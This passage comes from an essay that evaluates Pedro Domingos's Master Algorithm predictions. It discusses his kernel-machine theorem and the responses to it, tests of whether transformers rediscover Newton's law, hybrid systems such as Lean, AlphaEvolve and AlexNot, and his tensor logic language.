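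In October 2019 Domingos returned to his 2015 doubts about backpropagation in a filmed conversation with the investor Matt Turck at Data Driven NYC, a series of technology events (FirstMark, *Fireside Chat*). According to a paraphrase in the host's notes, he said more data and more graphics chips would not be enough to make backpropagation the Master Algorithm. Backpropagation solved credit assignment, he argued, but a real Master Algorithm must solve many problems. He wanted the tribes' methods merged so thoroughly that "it feels like using one thing".

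GPT-3 came out seven months later. It translated, answered questions and did some arithmetic after training on a single task, predicting the next word. This undermined Domingos's argument that each kind of problem needs its own algorithm, at least for problems that people can put into words. It did not refute his forecast, which was still open at the end of 2022. GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of words and still could not add five-digit numbers reliably, which fits his complaint that machines generalize much less well than people do.

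### Every network a kernel machine?

On 30 November 2020 Domingos posted *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). It was his answer to the question behind Jackel's bet, and he based it on Vapnik's side of the field. A kernel machine computes its output as

*y*(*x*) = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* *K*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*) + *b*,

where *x* is the new input, *x<sub>i</sub>* is a training example, *K* measures their similarity, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the example's coefficient. (Some kernel machines apply a further function to the result.) Domingos set out to show that every model trained by gradient descent, including every deep network trained with backpropagation, has nearly this form.

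His measure of similarity depends on the network's weights. The gradient at *x* lists how much a small change in each weight would change the output for *x*. Two inputs count as similar if the same weight changes move both outputs in the same direction. Multiplying their gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives the tangent kernel, *K<sub>t</sub>*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*), at moment *t* of training. Two pictures can be similar by this measure even if they have few pixels in common.

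The derivation takes four steps:

1. Gradient descent reduces the average error on the *N* training examples, so each example pushes the weights along its own gradient, with a force *e<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) that depends on how wrong the output for that example is. For squared error, the force is proportional to the correct answer minus the current output.
2. By the chain rule of calculus, a push from example *i* changes the output for a new input *x* in proportion to *e<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) × *K<sub>t</sub>*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*).
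3. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives *y*(*x*) = *y*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + (1/*N*) Σ ∫ *e<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) *K<sub>t</sub>*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*) d*t*, where *y*<sub>0</sub> is the output of the untrained network.
4. The path kernel, *K*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*) = ∫ *K<sub>t</sub>*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*) d*t*, is the total similarity over training. Multiplying and dividing each example's term by it gives *y*(*x*) = *y*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) + Σ *a<sub>i</sub>* *K*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*).

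The result is exact only for infinitely small training steps, hence "approximately" in the title.

Domingos drew large conclusions from the paper. In the slides for a talk, *Deep Networks Are Kernel Machines*, he wrote that deep networks are "just kernel machines with a particular kernel". Two days after the paper came out, he said in a University of Washington question-and-answer piece, *Uncovering secrets of the "black box"*, that gradient descent only memorizes the training examples and compares new ones with them. Deep learning's main selling point had been that it discovers new representations of the data, such as edges and shapes in place of raw pixels. Domingos now thought there was "not much representation learning going on inside these networks".

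He still saw advantages in neural networks over older kernel machines. A network does not have to store its examples, because its weights hold them in superposition, added together. He compared this to replacing 3 × 5 + 3 × 7 + 3 × 9 with 3 × 21, which gives the same answer with less work. He also hoped the theorem would help explain why a tiny change to a picture of a car can make a network label it an ostrich.

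### The trouble with the coefficients

Training fixes the coefficients in an ordinary kernel machine, but in Domingos's formula they depend on the new input, as he acknowledges in the paper. A toy case with one training example and two training stages of equal length shows why. The force from the example is 2 in the first stage and 1 in the second.

| New input | Similarity in stage 1 | Similarity in stage 2 | Path kernel | Contribution to output | Coefficient |
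|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 | 1.75 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 | 1.25 |

A and B are equally similar to the training example under the path kernel, so an ordinary kernel machine would have to give them the same output. The network gives them different outputs because A resembled the example when the network's error on it was large, and B resembled it later. Predicting the output therefore requires knowing what happened at each stage of training, in addition to the path kernel and the training data.

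Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find these coefficients hard to interpret and suggest stopping at the third step. They point out that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine. This result is sound but more modest than Domingos's title suggests. They also derive a version for training steps of ordinary size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. In their experiments, the kernel helped explain predictions on simple tasks. On a harder task, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on shapes too different from those in the training data, much as Domingos would expect.

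Other researchers have removed more of the approximation. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), Bell, Geyer and colleagues derived an exact kernel form for classifiers of finite size and computed it for realistic networks to machine precision. Their proof allows training steps of finite size. They also report that the kernels have unintuitive properties that may explain why networks fail on altered or unfamiliar inputs, which gives some support to Domingos's hope about the car and the ostrich. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), Guo, He and Morel extended the theorem to training on random batches of data and to popular methods such as Adam, although their formulas describe the network's expected output.

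### Do networks learn representations?

None of this work supports the claim that networks learn few new representations. An engineer usually chooses a support vector machine's kernel before training, but the path kernel depends on the network's gradients, which change as the network learns its weights from the data. A network that learns to detect wheels will come to treat two pictures of cars as similar, and the path kernel will include that similarity. Domingos's formula includes the learned representation in the kernel but does not show that the representation is small or unimportant.

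The kernel does stay fixed in one special case, when the network is infinitely wide and training barely changes any single weight. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that such idealized networks are equivalent to kernel machines, but that it was still uncertain whether practical networks are too. According to Guo and colleagues, the equivalence fails for networks of finite width. The best real networks do substantially better than counterparts whose kernel is fixed at the start, which would be surprising if networks did little representation learning. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the kernel also changed during training to reflect the classes in the data.

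Guo and colleagues nevertheless side with Domingos on one point, arguing that gradient descent selects features from a space the architecture fixes in advance rather than inventing them from nothing. That is true, but a large network's space is vast, and selecting useful features from it is what most researchers mean by learning a representation.

Domingos also concluded that the theorem unified connectionists, Bayesians and analogizers, three of his five tribes. It does describe in the same way any of their models that gradient descent can train, but many Bayesian methods don't use gradient descent. Naïve Bayes can learn by counting, for example, and other methods average over many hypotheses. A merger in the book's sense would also produce a learner that solves problems the separate algorithms can't, whereas the theorem changes none of the algorithms and gives no tribe a new ability.

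### Is "deep analogy" a hit?

The theorem and the success of attention both bear on Domingos's suggestion that "deep analogy" might dominate a future decade. One argument for calling it a hit is that attention compares items by similarity and averages the results, as weighted nearest-neighbor does. Another is that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given examples, it scored 65% on analogy questions from an old version of the SAT, the American college entrance test, compared with 57% for the average college applicant. If transformers are analogical learners, deep analogy became dominant within a few years of the book.

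The theorem does not strengthen this case, because it applies to every model trained by gradient descent, including the small neural networks of the 1980s. If training by gradient descent were enough to make a model an example of deep analogy, deep analogy would already have been dominant in 2015, when Domingos described it as still to come.

Transformers also don't match the book's recipe very well. Domingos wanted the efficiency of nearest-neighbor, which needs no training, but large transformers are among the most expensive programs ever trained. He wanted the mathematics of support vector machines, but attention does not maximize a margin. It is also not a standard kernel, because a word's query differs from its key, so "cup" can be more relevant to "it" than "it" is to "cup".

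The last ingredient was full analogical reasoning. The book's main example is structure mapping, a method from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, which matches the parts and relations of two things and then uses further facts about one to infer facts about the other. GPT-3's score suggests that a transformer can learn to do some of this, though nobody built the method into it. In his 2020 paper, Domingos still listed structure mapping among the techniques that might help machines learn better representations, so he evidently did not think deep networks had made it unnecessary.

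Domingos had also urged the analogizers to join forces because it was "raining deep models outside". The models that won came from the connectionists, who trained them with backpropagation. That makes it hard to defend scoring the forecast as a hit, but someone who counts any learned comparison as analogy could accept all these facts and still do so. For that reason, and because the forecast has no deadline, its verdict is "too vague to score".

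## Hybrid systems and tensor logic, 2023 to 2026

In 2015 Domingos said that a Master Algorithm would find Newton's law of gravity in data about planets and inclined planes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT tried something close to this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer only on orbits, then checked whether it had learned Newton's mechanics.

### The Newton test

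Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position in each sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But good predictions don't require Newton's law. Kepler predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained them with a force.

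Newton's law says that the force *F* between two bodies depends on their masses, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, and the distance *r* between them:

*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>.

A learner that had discovered this law should adapt easily to predicting forces. The researchers trained the network a little further on examples of true forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), so distance had no effect. As a control, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbor method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

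They also ran a small test on three commercial models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the other 440 values. The prompt did not mention forces. The answers were mostly poor. The models did not recognize that Newton's law applied, although it must have appeared many times in their training data. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have come out since.

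Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words, so the network began training with no information about which positions were close together. Its map of space was still too inaccurate after training to compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added noise during training to teach the network to recover from small errors. Their network predicted orbits well, but it still worked as Kepler did, by fitting ellipses rather than calculating forces. They could read the dimensions of each ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly (R² of 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9).

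The results reversed when they let the transformer see only the two most recent positions. Now they could read off the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Newton's mechanics explains why. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*<sup>2</sup>.

Once two positions are known, only the acceleration is missing, so a network that predicts well has to compute something close to it.

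The diagnosis is convincing, but the repaired network does not pass Domingos's test. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they already knew Newton's mechanics. Longer windows gave better predictions, so choosing the window by predictive accuracy alone would have kept the Keplerian model. All the orbits also circled a sun of the same mass, so the data could not show how the force depends on that mass. Finally, the network did not output a law, and Liu and colleagues found the force inside it because they knew what to look for.

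By the end of 2026, models trained on much of what people have written had done much harder things. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the releases that month in his blog post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, but the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

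These proofs do not pass the Newton test, because they started from centuries of written mathematics and the test starts from numbers alone. They do count toward Domingos's broader description of the Master Algorithm, which he said should take in existing knowledge as well as data, because these models used existing knowledge better than any earlier learner.

### What the other tribes supply

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs by the rules of formal logic, the symbolists' field. Suppose a language model has to prove that if *p* and *q* are true, then *q* and *p* are true. In Lean, it must write a procedure that turns any proof of "*p* and *q*" into a proof of "*q* and *p*". The correct procedure splits the proof of "*p* and *q*" into its two halves and swaps them. If the procedure doesn't swap them, Lean finds a proof of *p* where it needs a proof of *q*,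 and rejects the proof. A long proof consists of many such steps, and a persuasive but wrong argument will fail at one of them. People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means. Lean also learns nothing from checking proofs. It supplies the symbolists' deduction, but not the inverse deduction by which they hoped to learn new rules.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the method of the evolutionaries. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes that are educated guesses, rather than the random changes used in genetic programming. The system runs and scores the new programs, then keeps the best as parents for the next round.

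One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to multiply two four-by-four matrices with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. The schoolbook method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies four-by-four matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The language model's weights stayed the same throughout the search, so the improvement accumulated in the population of programs, which means evolution did some of the learning. Results got worse when Google DeepMind removed the evolutionary loop, and also when it used only a smaller language model.

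The Bayesian example is TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data described in *Nature* in January 2025. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables, which act as a prior, and it learned to approximate Bayesian predictions for new tables without further training on them.

AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), uses no neural networks. They built it for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that are easy for most people. Each puzzle shows a few grids of colored squares before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so memorizing old answers is little help. AlexNot runs an evolutionary search for programs that reproduce the examples, and favors those that compress the data most, much as Solomonoff favored short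 programs. It keeps a weighted set of possible answers rather than a single best guess. The system therefore combines ideas from the symbolists, evolutionaries and Bayesians.

AlexNot alone scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 edition, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores of the 2025 contest. The comparison favors AlexNot, because anyone can study the public puzzles, but contestants could not see the contest's private ones. Together with NVARC, the neural system that won the contest, AlexNot reached 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. AlexNot's two scores come from different puzzles, so their difference does not measure how much either system contributed. Large neural models had scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2 by then, though at a far higher cost.

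A variant called AlexNot-ODE rediscovered known differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. Newton described orbits with differential equations, so a symbolic learner looks better suited than a transformer to the Newton test.

### Unified or only connected?

Domingos distinguishes unifying the tribes from combining them. In *Tensor Logic* (2025), he complains that neurosymbolic AI combines deep learning modules with symbolic ones and often ends up with the shortcomings of both. He wants to unify the two approaches mathematically. Six years earlier, he had said that a real merger should feel like using one thing.

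By this standard, Lean and AlphaEvolve are combinations. A language model sends text to Lean, which returns a verdict, and an engineer could replace either one without changing the other. The same is true of AlphaEvolve's language model and its evolutionary loop. TabPFN is closer to unification because one network performs the whole task, but its prior comes from artificial data that people designed. AlexNot merges three tribes quite thoroughly, but its combination with NVARC only pools the answers of two finished systems, which is close to the voting scheme that Davis refused in 2015 to call a single algorithm.

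Many neurosymbolic researchers would accept the label "combination". They point out that neural networks are flexible but unreliable, while symbolic programs are reliable but inflexible, so each compensates for the other's weakness. For example, a language model's long proof deserves little trust until a proof checker such as Lean has verified it. These researchers also expect built-in knowledge to reduce the data and network size that learning requires.

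Advocates of scaling see the language model as the learner and everything else as its tools. On this view, a model that uses a proof checker has no more merged two paradigms than a mathematician with a calculator has. Lean dates from 2013 and genetic programming is decades older, but neither produced a proof of VP ≠ VNP until language models could write one. This is a strong argument that recent progress came from language models, but a weaker one that the tools are dispensable, since AlphaEvolve performed worse when Google DeepMind removed evolution from it. Some laboratories also use Lean's results as a training signal, so the checker influences the network's weights. Even then, the network learns to satisfy a symbolic system without becoming one itself. The best hybrids of 2026 connect the tribes effectively but do not unify them in Domingos's sense.

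### Tensor logic

Domingos had meanwhile been working on his own unification. When the newsletter Turing Post asked him in 2025 whether he was working on the Master Algorithm, he replied that he was "very close to publishing it". The paper on tensor logic came out that October. According to the newsletter, he believes tensor logic is the closest realization of the Master Algorithm yet. In his book, the closest was Markov logic.

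Tensor logic is a programming language with a single kind of statement, the tensor equation. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions: a list has one and an ordinary table has two. Domingos observes that a logical relation is also a table. Suppose Ann is Bob's sister and Bob is Cal's parent. The table "Sister" then has a 1 in Ann's row and Bob's column, and "Parent" has a 1 in Bob's row and Cal's column. All the other entries are 0. The rule "*x* is *z*'s aunt if *x* is *y*'s sister and *y* is *z*'s parent" becomes

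Aunt[*x*, *z*] = step(Σ<sub>*y*</sub> Sister[*x*, *y*] × Parent[*y*, *z*]),

where "step" turns any positive number into 1 and any other number into 0. To find out whether Ann is Cal's aunt, the program tries each of the three people as *y*.

| *y* | Sister[Ann, *y*] | Parent[*y*, Cal] | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1, so Ann is Cal's aunt. For each of the other eight pairs, the sum is 0. The threshold matters when a rule can hold in several ways. With the rule "*x* and *z* have a friend in common", the sum for two people with five common friends would be 5, which the threshold reduces to 1.

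Domingos leaves out the summation sign, a convention known as Einstein summation. An artificial neuron then has the same form as the aunt rule, Y = step(W[*i*] X[*i*]), with numerical weights in place of truth values. So does the main step of attention:

Attn[*p*, *d*] = Comp[*p*, *p*′] Val[*p*′, *d*].

Here *p* and *p*′ are positions in the text, Comp holds the attention weights and Val holds the values. Position *p*′ has the same role as Bob did for Ann and Cal. Domingos writes a whole transformer in about a dozen equations, using a few extra functions he calls "syntactic sugar". He also gives equations for kernel machines and for the Bayesians' graphical models, but none for genetic programming, so the language covers four of the five tribes.

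Learning is simple to set up, though the user normally has to choose the equations. The derivative of an equation with respect to one of its tables is the product of the other tables, so backpropagation can train any program once smooth functions replace the thresholds. In his slides, also called *Tensor Logic*, Domingos's entire advice on symbolic AI is "Just write it in Prolog." According to the paper, however, Prolog's functions need additional machinery, while rules in Datalog, a simpler relative of Prolog, work unchanged.

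The correspondence between rules and equations is exact, but so far it has only provided a new notation. A transformer written in tensor logic gives the same answers as one written in Python. Any new ability has to come from programs that combine rules with learned parameters.

### Reasoning at different temperatures

The mixture that interests Domingos most is reasoning in embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an object. The program compares two embeddings by taking their dot product, as attention does with queries and keys. If the embeddings are random and suitably scaled, an object compared with itself gives 1, and two different objects give roughly 0. The program can store a set of objects as the sum of their embeddings. Comparing this sum with an object's embedding gives about 1 if the object is in the set and about 0 if it is not. For *N* objects and embeddings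 of *D* numbers, the typical error is √(*N*/*D*). With 100 objects and 10,000 numbers that is 0.1, so a cutoff of one half will rarely give a wrong answer. Domingos stores relations and rules in a similar way, which lets the program chain rules without returning to the original tables.

Learned embeddings add analogy. Similar objects get similar embeddings, so a conclusion about one carries over in part to the other. A temperature, *T*, controls how much carries over, through the function

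σ(*x*, *T*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*/*T*</sup>).

Domingos says that a temperature of 0 makes the reasoning purely deductive, but the programmer first has to subtract a cutoff from the similarity. Otherwise, the formula turns every positive similarity into 1 at very low temperatures, so a merely similar object would count as identical. With a cutoff of 0.9, the weights are as follows.

| Temperature | The object itself (similarity 1) | A similar object (similarity 0.8) |
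|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

At the lowest temperature, only facts about the object itself matter. Facts about a similar object gain weight as the temperature rises, until they matter almost as much. Domingos suggests a temperature of 0 for mathematical truths and a high one for rules that combine weak evidence. Using similar objects this way gives the analogizers a real role, which they never had in Markov logic, and comes close to the "deep analogy" he imagined in 2015.

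In a revised version of *Tensor logic*, Domingos (2026) claims that this kind of reasoning is transparent, because the user can extract the intermediate results at any point, and immune to hallucinations if the temperature is low enough. The claim about hallucinations is true only in a narrow sense, because deduction from a false fact gives false conclusions at any temperature. Lowering the temperature also switches off the analogies, which the program needs for cases that its rules do not cover. Domingos reports no experiments that show how well a program can balance deduction and analogy.

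### Tests and reception

In *Implementing Tensor Logic*, Shah and Zadrozny (2026) published what they call the first open-source implementation of tensor logic and thanked Domingos for his feedback. Their program started from 1,727 parent-child links in the Bible and applied the rule for ancestors repeatedly until it found no new pairs. After 74 rounds it had found 33,945 ancestor-descendant pairs, and the result passed all their checks. This confirms that the equations work as logic, which few people doubted.

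Shah and Zadrozny also trained embeddings on facts such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" and "Japan is in Asia". By chaining the two relations, the program found the right continent for all seven capitals listed, although no training fact linked a capital to a continent. The hardest test was FB15k-237, a standard collection of facts about 14,541 people, places and things, in which the program fills in missing links. Each question scores 1 if the program ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on, and the final score is the average. Tensor logic scored 0.307. A well-known method from 2013 scores about 0.29, and one of the best recent systems scores 0.478. Shah and Zadrozny say they wanted to validate the mathematics, not to set a record. They did not test a transformer or the temperature setting, which leaves Domingos's most important claims untested. In 2026 Domingos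 still listed a fast version for graphics chips among the next steps.

Turing Post welcomed tensor logic as a serious attempt at a common language for AI. A reviewer for the journal Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence wrote that the paper had "a lack of novelty" that no revision could fix. The reviewer's main example was TensorLog, which William Cohen introduced in 2016 and which already turned Datalog rules into operations on tables that backpropagation can train. The reviewer had used AI to compile the list of earlier work, but the point about TensorLog is sound. It weakens the claim that the aunt equation was a discovery more than it weakens the idea of writing transformers, kernel machines and rules in one small language. It is unclear whether the journal accepted the paper.

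Like tensor logic, *A tensor network formalism for neuro-symbolic AI* (Goessmann, Schütte and colleagues, 2026) represents logical formulas and probabilities as tensors. It also provides a Python library. Adding up the entries in a formula's table gives the number of ways to make the formula true. The table for "(*A* or *B*) and not *C*" has eight entries, three of which are 1, so there are three ways. But the table doubles in size with each new variable. Goessmann and colleagues split large tables into networks of small ones, but acknowledge that calculating with these networks is still hard in general. Domingos concedes that exact answers for graphical models in tensor logic can likewise require an exponentially larger program. The heavy computation required for inference held back Markov logic, and a better notation does not remove that problem.

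Domingos's opinion of neural networks has changed little since 2015. In the Eye on AI podcast episode *Can AI Ever Reach AGI?*, he argues that deep learning alone will not produce artificial general intelligence, and that the way forward is to unify all five paradigms. The episode notes describe transformers like GPT-4 as impressive but incomplete. In the 2026 version of his paper, he objects that language models are opaque and can hallucinate even at a temperature of 0, where they always choose the most probable next word. He is right about that, since the most probable word can be false. He also calls tensor logic the ideal language for models that do mathematics or write code. In mathematics, though, language models can already use Lean to check their work reliably. Tensor logic would be more valuable in subjects such as medicine or law, which have no equivalent of Lean, but reliable rules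 are much harder to write there.
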